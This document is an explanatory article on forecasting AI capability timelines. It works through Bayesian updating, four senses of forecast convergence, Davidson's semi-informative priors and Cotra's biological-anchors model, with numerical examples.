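# Uncertainty and convergence in forecasts of AI capability timelines

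## What a timeline forecast says, and what it means for one to converge

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a defined level of capability. Forecasters build them by surveying experts, projecting the growth of computing power, extrapolating test scores, or simulating how AI might speed up its own development. Their results differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that models AI progress, has one of the earlier forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews a 2023 survey of AI researchers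 whose median was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone.

Timeline forecasts can converge in several senses, which are easier to tell apart once it is clear what a single forecast contains.

### Reading the curve

A forecast is most useful when written as a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the milestone has happened by each date. The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% interval runs from the date where it crosses 10% to the date where it crosses 90%. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland put the probability of an "automated coder" at 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His 80% interval starts five years before the median and ends more than fifty years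 after it. Timeline forecasts usually extend further after the median than before it, because a milestone that hasn't happened yet can't be dated earlier than today, while there is no limit on how late it could arrive.

The capability may also never arrive. If a forecaster gives "never" a 15% chance, their cumulative probability curve levels off at 85%, so it has a median but no 90th percentile or average date. The last 10% of Lifland's forecast covers every date after 2085 as well as the chance that the capability never arrives.

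A single number drawn from such a curve can mislead badly. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year (the mode) is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will arrive by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord argues that if Kokotajlo summed this up as "4 years", almost everyone would hear "between 3 and 5 years".

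Newspapers have made a related mistake. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticized several for comparing the group's old mode with its new model's output when every input is set to its median. That output can differ considerably from the median of all the simulations, because the model does not simply add its inputs together. In a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI had moved from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months.

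### What counts as arrival

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better, but a forecaster still has to choose which event to date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, companies build it into widely used products and work. Later still, it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between these events can be long. American manufacturing took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains, although software spreads much faster than electric motors did. So a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 may both be right.

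The date in a forecast depends on its conditions as well as its definitions. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's documentation implied that its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, while some of its members assumed they did not. The project's forecasts are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Such a forecast should give an earlier date than a forecast of what will actually happen, even if both come from people with the same beliefs about the technology.

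### How data change a forecast

Many recent forecasts lean on one quantity, the doubling time of AI's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Suppose a forecaster starts out believing that this length doubles about every 7 months, with a standard deviation of 1 month. That belief is the prior. New measurements then give an estimate of 4 months, with a standard error of 0.5. The likelihood is the probability of getting those measurements under each possible true doubling time, and here it peaks at 4. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the belief after seeing the data:

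$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the doubling time and $y$ the data. When both pieces are normal distributions, the multiplication comes down to a weighted average, and each weight is one over the squared standard deviation. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the data a weight of 4:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1\times 7 + 4\times 4}{1+4} = 4.6, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{1+4}} \approx 0.45$$

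The forecaster's estimate ends up near the data because the data are more precise than the prior. With a vaguer prior (a standard deviation of 2 months), the estimate would have been 4.2 months, and with a firmer one (0.5 months), it would have been 5.5. This dependence on the prior is called prior sensitivity, and it normally fades as data accumulate.

The width of the posterior depends only on the two standard deviations, not on how far the data lie from the prior. Here the data and the prior are 3 months apart, about 2.7 times the spread the forecaster should have expected. A gap that large should make the forecaster wonder whether the prior was overconfident or the measurements were off, but the formula still gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.45 months.

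Real updates are similar but involve more judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland started from a median doubling time of 5.5 months. After a revised version of the test and results for new AI systems, Kokotajlo moved to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

### Parameters on which the data are silent

To get from a doubling time to a date, the forecaster also needs the number of doublings still to come. If ten are left, at 4.6 months each, they will take 46 months, with a standard deviation of 4.5 months. The number left depends on how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. More precise measurements of today's systems do very little to narrow that down, so the forecaster's estimate of it stays close to the prior.

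In the same update, Kokotajlo cut this requirement from 3 years to 1 year (at an 80% success rate) because the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings. At 4.6 months per doubling, that brings the date forward by about seven months, more than the standard deviation above.

*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) gives an exact version of the problem. In an HIV study of 787 people, 699 tests came back negative, 52 came back positive, and 36 results were missing. If the prior treats every share of positives among the missing results, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, so does the posterior, for any dataset, even an infinite one. Prevalence in the sample could be anywhere from about 6.6%, if none of the missing results were positive, to 11.2%, if all of them were. Testing more people, with the same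 proportion of results missing, would give more precise estimates of the two ends of that range but would not bring them together.

However, as Gustafson also notes, learning about one parameter can indirectly narrow another whose possible values depend on it. This probably applies to the required time horizon. If a system with a horizon of 20 hours plainly has not replaced a company's engineers, the requirement must be above 20 hours. Each new system that falls short rules out a few more of the prior's lowest values but leaves its upper end where the forecaster set it.

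### Noise, parameters and structure

*Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020), a guide to applied Bayesian statistics, distinguishes uncertainty in the observations, in a model's parameters and in its structure. A forecast based on time horizons has all three. The observations are noisy because testers run each AI system on a limited set of tasks, and another set would have given a somewhat different horizon. The doubling time and the required horizon are unknown parameters. The structure is uncertain because nobody knows which equation the growth follows.

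The last of these can easily be the largest. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, so ten doublings of 4.6 months take 46 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, which is a form of superexponential growth, ten doublings take 30 months and the horizon is infinite by month 46. The error bar on the doubling time does not cover this 16-month difference, because it was calculated by assuming that one of the two equations is right.

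Modellers can turn part of the structural question into a parameter, so that the output reflects uncertainty about it. The AI Futures Model has a setting for how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon gets. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this setting alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The spread of the forecast therefore depends heavily on the prior for that setting.

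The model has no setting for other structural errors that nobody has thought of yet, so Lifland adjusted for them by hand. He moved the model's median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mostly to allow for "unknown model limitations and mistakes" and for shortages of training data. He had some reason to do this, since the AI Futures Project reported that its median for full coding automation had moved later by roughly three to five years between April and December 2025, and that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

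Averaging over several models is another remedy, but the resulting weights can be misleading. In the HIV example, Gustafson gave equal prior weight to two models, one of which assumed that results went missing at random. That model's posterior probability was 79%, although the data cannot test its assumption. This preference was a side effect of the other model's prior, which made such a small proportion of missing results unlikely.

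### Four meanings of convergence

People may say that a forecast has converged when any of these has happened:

- The fitting algorithm has settled. Most models have no neat formula for the posterior, so software explores it by simulation, usually in several independent runs called chains. Sampler convergence means that the chains have explored it well enough for their output to be trusted, and checks such as R-hat test for this by comparing the chains with one another.
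- Different methods give similar dates.
- The estimate stops moving as data accumulate.
- Forecasters come to agree with each other.

None of these implies another. A settled algorithm guarantees only that the computer has found the posterior of the model it was given. Gelman and colleagues fitted a model of golf putting with one unknown, the spread of angles at which golfers hit the ball. The model matched the data well and estimated the spread at 1.53 degrees, with a standard error of 0.02. Some years later they obtained records of putts from up to 75 feet, and beyond 20 feet golfers succeeded less often than the model predicted. The model had left out speed, which a golfer also has to get right. An expanded model that included speed estimated the spread at 1.02 degrees, about 25 of the original standard errors away, though differences between the two datasets may account for part of the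 change. The original computation had worked, but its standard error measured noise on the assumption that the equation was right.

Choosing a better algorithm does not solve this. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares several ways of computing Bayesian results when the fitted model omits a term it should include. In general, none stayed valid, though simulation did slightly better than a cruder approximation.

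An algorithm can also fail to converge when the model is correct. In another example, Gelman and colleagues simulated data from the sum of two declining exponential curves, then fitted that same model. When the two rates of decline were close together, a single curve matched the data almost as well, and the sampler failed to converge. It converged once they added a mild prior on each parameter, which supplied information missing from the data. Passing a convergence check therefore doesn't prove that the data alone determine the answer.

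Agreement between forecasting methods is stronger evidence when the methods are more independent. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made three estimates of when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The dates were close together, which the group took as "a somewhat encouraging sign". This is some evidence for the forecast, because the three indicators could have produced different dates. But all three fed into the same larger model with the same projections of computing power, so a mistake in the model or the projections would shift all three dates together.

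As data accumulate, an estimate may settle on the wrong value, as the golf model would have with any number of short putts. Timeline estimates have not settled much. The AI Futures Project reconstructs Kokotajlo's median for AGI as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2027 at the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now, but even a good forecaster may make large revisions that nobody could have predicted.

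On average, new data reduce the variance of a forecast or leave it unchanged, but a particular observation can increase it. For example, a forecaster might give 90% probability to a doubling time of 4 months and 10% to one of 8 months, for a standard deviation of 1.2 months. A test has a 90% chance of coming out "slow" if the true doubling time is 8 months, and a 10% chance if it is 4. A slow result, which has an 18% chance of occurring under the forecaster's prior, would make the two doubling times equally likely and raise the standard deviation to 2 months. The other result, with an 82% chance, would lower it to about 0.4 months. The average variance over both outcomes is lower than the variance before the test.

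A forecast can also spread over more years when the milestone comes to look more distant, partly because computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly further out. When a reader asked whether a year of new data would reduce the uncertainty about the automated coder, the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, but that the uncertainty "could easily go up".

Two forecasters who accept the same doubling time but differ on the required horizon can keep giving different dates no matter how many AI systems METR tests. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Forecasters can also come to agree without any new data, because they listen to each other. Kokotajlo calculated from surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic that the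 speed-up from AI coding tools (counting only the gain over unaided work) was doubling about every 3.6 months. The AI Futures Project explains that he set his median at 5 months partly in deference to two researchers who felt the true figure was longer. Anyone who then pools the three opinions counts some of them twice.

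## Davidson's forecast from past failures: when the prior does the work

In the worked example of a doubling time, the data had four times the weight of the prior. A forecast can also depend almost entirely on its prior. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Since then, they have learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson asked what this person should believe about when AGI will arrive.

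Davidson wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. These figures depend mostly on a judgement about how hard AGI should have looked before anyone tried to build it.

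### Laplace's rule and its generalisation

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the $N$ days so far. He assumed that the daily chance of a sunrise is fixed but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. His rule of succession then gives a probability of $(N+1)/(N+2)$.

Davidson first applied this rule to AI, with each calendar year as one trial. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of another failure the next year was 65/66, and the chance of a success in the 16 years to the end of 2036 was 20%. He rejected this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. The rule's results also depend on the length of a trial. If each month is a trial, the ten-year figure rises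 to 99%.

His remedy was to keep the form of the rule and let the forecaster choose the starting chance. Let $\theta$ be the unknown yearly chance of success. Its prior is a Beta(1, $b$) distribution, which has density

$$p(\theta) = b(1-\theta)^{b-1}$$

and mean $1/(1+b)$. That mean is the chance of success in the first year. A year without AGI has probability $1-\theta$, so by Bayes' rule $n$ such years multiply the prior by $(1-\theta)^n$. The result is another Beta distribution, with $b+n$ in place of $b$, and the chance of success in the next year is now

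$$\frac{1}{1+b+n}$$

To get the chance of $m$ further failures, multiply the yearly chances of failure together. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

$$\frac{b+n}{b+n+1}\times\frac{b+n+1}{b+n+2}\times\dots\times\frac{b+n+m-1}{b+n+m}=\frac{b+n}{b+n+m}$$

The chance of at least one success within $m$ years is therefore

$$\frac{m}{b+n+m}$$

Laplace's rule is the case $b=1$. When $b$ is larger, it acts like a number of failures that the forecaster counts before research begins. At the start, the forecaster gives success a 50% chance of coming within $b$ years. A first-year chance of 1/300 means $b=299$, so a forecaster who chose it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of taking more than 299 years.

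### Why 64 failures barely move the answer

With $b=299$, $n=64$ and $m=16$, the formula gives $16/379$, or 4.2%. The table compares this with other starting points.

| First-year chance | Chance of no AGI by 2020, as seen in 1956 | Next-year chance after 64 failures | AGI in the first 16 years, as seen in 1956 | AGI in the 16 years to 2036, as seen in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 1/66 | 94% | 20% |
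| 1/100 | 61% | 1/164 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 1/364 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 1/1064 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The formula only adds the failures to $b$, and 64 is small compared with 299 or 999. Halving a first-year chance of 1/300 would take 300 failures. Someone who started with that chance already thought it 82% likely that AGI would not arrive by 2020, so they learned little when it didn't. Under Laplace's rule, the same 64 years without AGI would have been very surprising, and they cut the 16-year forecast from 94% to 20%.

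The failures also provide little evidence about which starting point is right, since they are only about one and a half times as likely under 1/1000 as under 1/100. A forecaster who initially gave the two equal weight would end up with 61% on 1/1000 and 39% on 1/100, which would lower their forecast for 2036 from 5.2% to 4.4%. If AI research kept failing, the forecasts from the two starting points would eventually converge, but their 16-year forecasts would not come within a factor of two of each other until 2741, after 785 failures.

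The record of past failures keeps the formula's answer at or below 16/80, or 20%, however small $b$ is. Davidson concluded from this that sceptics whose probability for 2036 is well under 5% can't justify it mainly by pointing to decades of failure. They must have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or have other evidence.

The 1 in Beta(1, $b$) is also a choice. Davidson called it the number of virtual successes, and it sets how firmly the forecaster holds to the first-year chance as failures accumulate. With a value of 1, fifty failures lower a chance of 1/100 to 1/150. With 0.1 they lower it to 1/600, and with 10 only to 1/105. Davidson found the first change far too large and the second too small, and he preferred values between 0.5 and 1. Moving from 1 to 0.5 lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%, so this choice matters much less than the first-year chance.

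### Where the first-year chance comes from

Davidson chose that number by looking at four reference classes, groups of past cases that AGI might resemble. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failed projects, he set his conservative estimate at a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years of work, which corresponds to 1/300. An optimistic reading gave 1/50.

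Davidson got a lower figure from technologies that transformed work and society. If history contains two of them, the yearly chance of AGI should be under about 1/130. He also applied the same method to other technologies under development in 2020, and found that the chance had to stay below roughly 1/100 to avoid predicting an implausible number of breakthroughs. The best data came from notable mathematical conjectures, about one in 170 of which is solved in a given year, but he thought these were the least relevant to AGI.

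Davidson thought all of these arguments were fairly weak. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, and said a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Dividing or multiplying 1/300 by three gives a forecast for 2036 of about 1.6% or 8.9%, a much larger effect than that of the 64 failures.

### Start dates, researchers and compute

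Moving the start of research matters little if the first-year chance is low. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8%. One could also start in 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Davidson weighted each year by technological progress, which was far slower in the ancient world, so all the years before 1956 counted as only 139 modern ones and the forecast fell to 3.1%. Counting every year equally would lower it to 0.22%.

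Changing what counts as a trial has a larger effect. Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, so a faster-growing field goes through more trials each year. He took 4.3% a year, the long-run growth rate of American research, as typical, and estimated that AI research had grown by about 11% a year. AI therefore went through about 2.6 times as many trials as a typical field. In the formula, the 64 years of failure become about 164 and the 16 years ahead become about 41, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is $41/(299+164+41)$, or 8%. The additional future trials raise the chance more than the additional past failures lower it.

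He also defined trials as 1% increases in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system, which raised the central estimate to 15%. He expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036, and spending on the largest training run to grow from about $4.6 million in 2020 to between $100 million and $100 billion. He gave half the weight in this estimate to models in which serious attempts had only recently begun, so there were few failures to count. Some of these models used estimates of the computation done by brains or by evolution, an idea central to the training-compute forecasts his colleague Ajeya Cotra was then developing.

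For the overall forecast, Davidson set the initial weights by intuition, giving 30% to each kind of trial (years, researchers and compute) and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then updated the weights, which reduced those of models that had given a high probability of AGI by 2020. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

Davidson's low figure of 1% combines a first-year chance of 1/1000 with no weight on compute, and his high figure of 18% combines 1/100 with mostly late start dates. The range between them is an informal check of how sensitive the forecast is to the prior. He once calls it a confidence interval, but it is neither that nor a credible interval, because he states no probability for it. Statisticians can also test prior sensitivity formally by refitting a model under several priors.

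### The case for such a prior, and the objections

This method can be used when nobody can measure how far off a goal is. Forecasters state how hard they initially thought the problem was, then calculate how much the record of failure should change that estimate. The method also allows for very long waits. With a starting probability of 1/300, it gives a 20% chance, as of 1956, that AGI would take more than 1,200 years.

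The choice of reference class is an obvious weakness. Reviewers of the report suggested others, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality or turning lead into gold. Davidson replied that AGI differs from the ancient ambitions because a serious field is working on it, most relevant experts think it feasible, and human beings show that general intelligence can exist. Those are good reasons not to treat AGI like alchemy, but they don't show whether it is a typical research goal or an unusually hard one, and the choice between 1/100 and 1/1000 depends on that.

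Treating years as repeated, identical trials also looks wrong. AGI could hardly have arrived in 1957, yet the basic model assigns that year a higher probability of AGI arriving than any later year. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the framework, objected that a "first trial" isn't a clear-cut event and can't have a sensible probability.

In reply, Davidson built models in which AGI needs several independent achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years unchanged. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moved from the early years to later ones. Models in which the steps had to come in order gave similar results after about fifty years. He concluded that other reasonable distributions would probably change his answer by less than a factor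 of two, though he conceded that his argument for this was not conclusive.

However, that reply works only for a forecaster who has no idea how many achievements are still missing. If a forecaster knows that three independent achievements are missing, and that researchers have pursued each for 64 years, Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of being reached by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.8%. A little knowledge about the state of the field can therefore matter more than all the assumptions about trials, and the framework excludes such knowledge by design. Davidson defended the exclusion by saying that he was offering a starting point and that readers should add whatever else they knew.

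### What has outweighed it since

Davidson also said that a prior like this stops being useful when people can measure how far they have come towards a goal and how fast they are moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters now have several candidates for such a measure, including time horizons. None of them directly measures how far away AGI is, but each gives far more information about the rate of progress than another year without AGI does.

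Since 2020, someone who followed only this rule would have grown steadily more doubtful about AGI by 2036, while AI systems became able to do hours of skilled software work. Davidson suggested that readers who thought the systems of the day were nowhere near AGI could assume there would be none by 2025, which lowered his forecast from 8% to 4.6%. In the simple version with a first-year chance of 1/300, there have now been 69 years without AGI and 11 remain, so the forecast falls from 16/379 to 11/379, or 2.9%.

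Kokotajlo's median of December 2030 for AGI implies a probability above 50% by 2036. To get from a prior of 8% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The required ratio is 4.6 for a prior of 18% and 99 for a prior of 1%. If two forecasters start from 18% and 1% and both put the ratio at 20, the first ends up at 81% and the second at 17%.

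## Biological anchors: a forecast built from compute trends

In her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train one such model with the algorithms of 2020, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. She then projected when a developer could afford that much computation. She warned that her estimates were "very much in flux", but the report became the best-known timeline forecast of the early 2020s.

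### Six estimates of the requirement

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the six answers she considered, which she called anchors.

One anchor is the amount of computation a human brain performs while growing up. The blogger Scott Alexander explains the calculation in *Biological Anchors* (2022). A brain performs perhaps $10^{15}$ operations a second and takes about $10^9$ seconds to grow up, which gives $10^{24}$ FLOP. That was only slightly more than it took to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, which was not transformative. Human designs also tend to be less efficient than nature's. After adjusting for this, Cotra put the median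 at about $10^{28}$ FLOP.

The evolution anchor counts all the computation nervous systems have ever done. Nervous systems have existed for about $10^{16}$ seconds, with about $10^{20}$ animals alive at any moment. Cotra treated the average animal as a nematode worm doing $10^5$ operations a second, which gives a total of $10^{41}$ operations.

Three more anchors, which together get most of the weight, estimate the compute needed to train a neural network that processes about as much as a brain. Cotra allowed the network $10^{16}$ operations a second, ten times the estimate for the brain, and about $10^{15}$ parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). She then used scaling laws, which describe how much data a network of a given size needs, to estimate that training would take about $H \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. $H$ is the effective horizon, which is how many seconds of experience it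 takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be years for running a company. Cotra couldn't measure $H$ for transformative work, so she used three ranges, each covering a factor of a thousand. The shortest runs from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a midpoint of about 30 seconds on a logarithmic scale. That midpoint gives $3 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, close to the $10^{32}$ in Epoch AI's summary.

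The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing speed but gives the model only as many parameters as human DNA has bytes, and it assumes a horizon of years.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime learning | 5% | $10^{28}$ |
| Neural network, short tasks | 20% | $10^{32}$ |
| Genome | 10% | $10^{33}$ |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 30% | $3 \times 10^{34}$ |
| Neural network, long tasks | 15% | $10^{37}$ |
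| Evolution | 10% | $10^{41}$ |
| None of these: the true requirement is much higher | 10% | |

These are the weights as Alexander reports them. Epoch AI reports 15% for short tasks and 20% for long ones, but the same weights otherwise. Both versions are Cotra's judgements of plausibility. She named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty, and it alone spans nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

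### From a requirement to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP. Cotra assumed the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it was a million times cheaper. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required for training every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor, and that spending on the largest training run would reach a billion dollars in 2025, then double every two years until it equaled 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

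If a training run required $10^{33}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, it would have cost ten quadrillion dollars that year. If better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, it falls to $4 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP by 2040. Hardware prices also halve eight times over that period, so a dollar buys $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and the run costs about 150 billion dollars. By then, spending on the largest run has doubled seven and a half times to about 180 billion dollars, which is enough to pay for it.

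Cotra repeated this for her whole distribution of requirements and got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. She also gave a conservative and an aggressive version. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the medians as 2090 for the conservative version, 2050 for the main one and 2040 for the aggressive one. The chances of transformative AI by 2036 were 2%, 18% and 45%, respectively.

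### Which inputs move the date

If $G$ is the gap in orders of magnitude between today's largest training run and the requirement, the wait in years is

$$T = \frac{G}{h + a}$$

where $h$ is what cheaper hardware and higher spending add each year, and $a$ is what algorithms add. Suppose the gap is 8 and $h$ is 0.5. If algorithms halve the requirement every 3 years, $a$ is 0.1 and the wait is about 13 years. If they halve it every 8 months, $a$ is 0.45 and the wait is about 8 years. Getting the requirement itself wrong by a factor of ten would change the longer wait by only 1.7 years. A mistake about algorithms can therefore cost as much as a thousandfold mistake about the brain.

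The same arithmetic explains a coincidence that made Alexander nervous in 2022. Cotra's requirements ranged from the compute of a human childhood to that of all of evolution, yet four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. The median forecast was 2052 on the forecasting site Metaculus and 2062 in a survey of AI experts. Cotra's three trends together add 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, so the median requirements for short and medium tasks, which differ by a factor of 300, are met only about six years apart. All six anchors also share those trends, so their agreement was weak evidence that any of them was right.

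Alexander also altered the weights, cut the spending cap to a tenth, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up algorithmic progress, all at the same time. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which he took as a sign that the changes had little effect. However, faster algorithmic progress made the date earlier while most of the other changes made it later, so their effects partly cancelled out. Varying one input at a time would have shown more clearly how much each one mattered.

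Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research concluded that the forecast was overconfident because Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide distribution but used single values for inputs such as the halving time of hardware prices and the rate of algorithmic progress.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 35%. Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. She had previously imagined a model that could do almost any remote job, especially scientific research. In the update, she thought that automating most of AI research and engineering would suffice, because the resulting systems could quickly develop the remaining capabilities.

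That made short horizons more plausible too. Programming has plenty of training data and is easy to split into small steps, and a system built for it might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Cotra therefore put more weight on simply enlarging language models to roughly the size of a brain.

Her other reasons mattered less. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected. Her simple trend lines also left out the possibility that commercial success could attract more research money and that early AI systems could speed up research. Finally, she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. On her original trends, correcting this brings the forecast forward by about two and a half years.

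Much of the ten-year shift therefore came from rethinking what the milestone required, which no measurement had settled. She did not list the rate of algorithmic progress among her reasons. A reader who had heard that newer data pointed to a halving every year asked in the comments whether she still assumed one every 2.5 years.

### The trends since 2020

Cotra's inputs can now be checked against developers' actual spending and progress. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander found that her estimates for spending and hardware prices were close, but her estimate for algorithmic progress was much too low. She had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%, a tripling. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gave a similar estimate, about 3.5 times a year, by comparing training compute with time horizons within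 two families of language models.

Tripling algorithmic efficiency each year halves the compute requirement every seven or eight months. If the example above uses this rate, keeps Cotra's other trends and ignores her ceiling on algorithmic progress, a requirement of $10^{33}$ FLOP becomes affordable in 2030 instead of 2040. The median requirement for medium tasks becomes affordable in about 2032.

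Cotra had based her figure mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that matching the 2012 performance of AlexNet, an image classifier, took 44 times less computation by 2019, which meant the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can work directly on a benchmark but could make only indirect progress on a transformative task. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this component of her model than on the other three main ones.

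The lengthening was only part of the problem, because even a halving every 16 months is growth of 1.7 times a year, far below a tripling. According to Alexander, later research showed that the measured pace can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings. Hernandez and Brown's data were sound, but Cotra needed a different quantity.

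Today's estimates of algorithmic progress have a similar weakness. John Crox warns in *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (2025) that gains may differ between domains, and that better algorithms may not act like a simple multiplier on computation. Forecasters assume they do when they use effective compute, which is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

The retrospectives also disagree about how much the forecasts underestimated growth in effective compute. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year but that it grew 10.7-fold. Crox gives 2.5-fold for Davidson's model and about 12-fold for the measured rate. The trends in Cotra's report multiply to about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, which suggests that Crox's larger gap is more accurate.

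There is much less evidence about the anchors themselves. Crox put the leading systems of late 2024 at about $10^{27}$ effective FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. The figure is about $10^{28}$ when measured against 2020 algorithms, which is the median of the lifetime anchor. Since those systems were not transformative, a forecaster should now give that anchor less than its original 5% weight. The evidence has little bearing on the higher anchors, which held 85% of the weight.

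### Davidson's takeoff model

In a 2023 report, Davidson extended this approach to the period when AI does part of the work. His best guess was that going from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do all of them would take four orders of magnitude more effective compute. In his simulations, the median time for developers to get from one to the other was three years.

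Davidson estimated the total compute requirement using the same method as Cotra, as the AI Futures Project notes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). He added a feedback loop in which partly capable AI speeds up research on hardware and software, a structure the AI Futures Model inherits. His central scenario reached full automation of the economy in about 2040.

The forecast later moved to 2030 because Crox replaced two inputs, though forecasters sometimes describe the change as the correction of an error. He used Epoch AI's measured growth in effective compute, and he re-estimated the compute requirement from what AI could already do. He guessed that systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research and development, then applied Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more compute. That cut the requirement from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times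 10^{32}$ FLOP.

| Inputs changed in Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then built three scenarios, which ranged from 2026 to 2035 and averaged 2030. Growth slowed in the central and conservative scenarios. In the aggressive one, growth did not slow and AI automated every task by the end of 2026, which will not happen.

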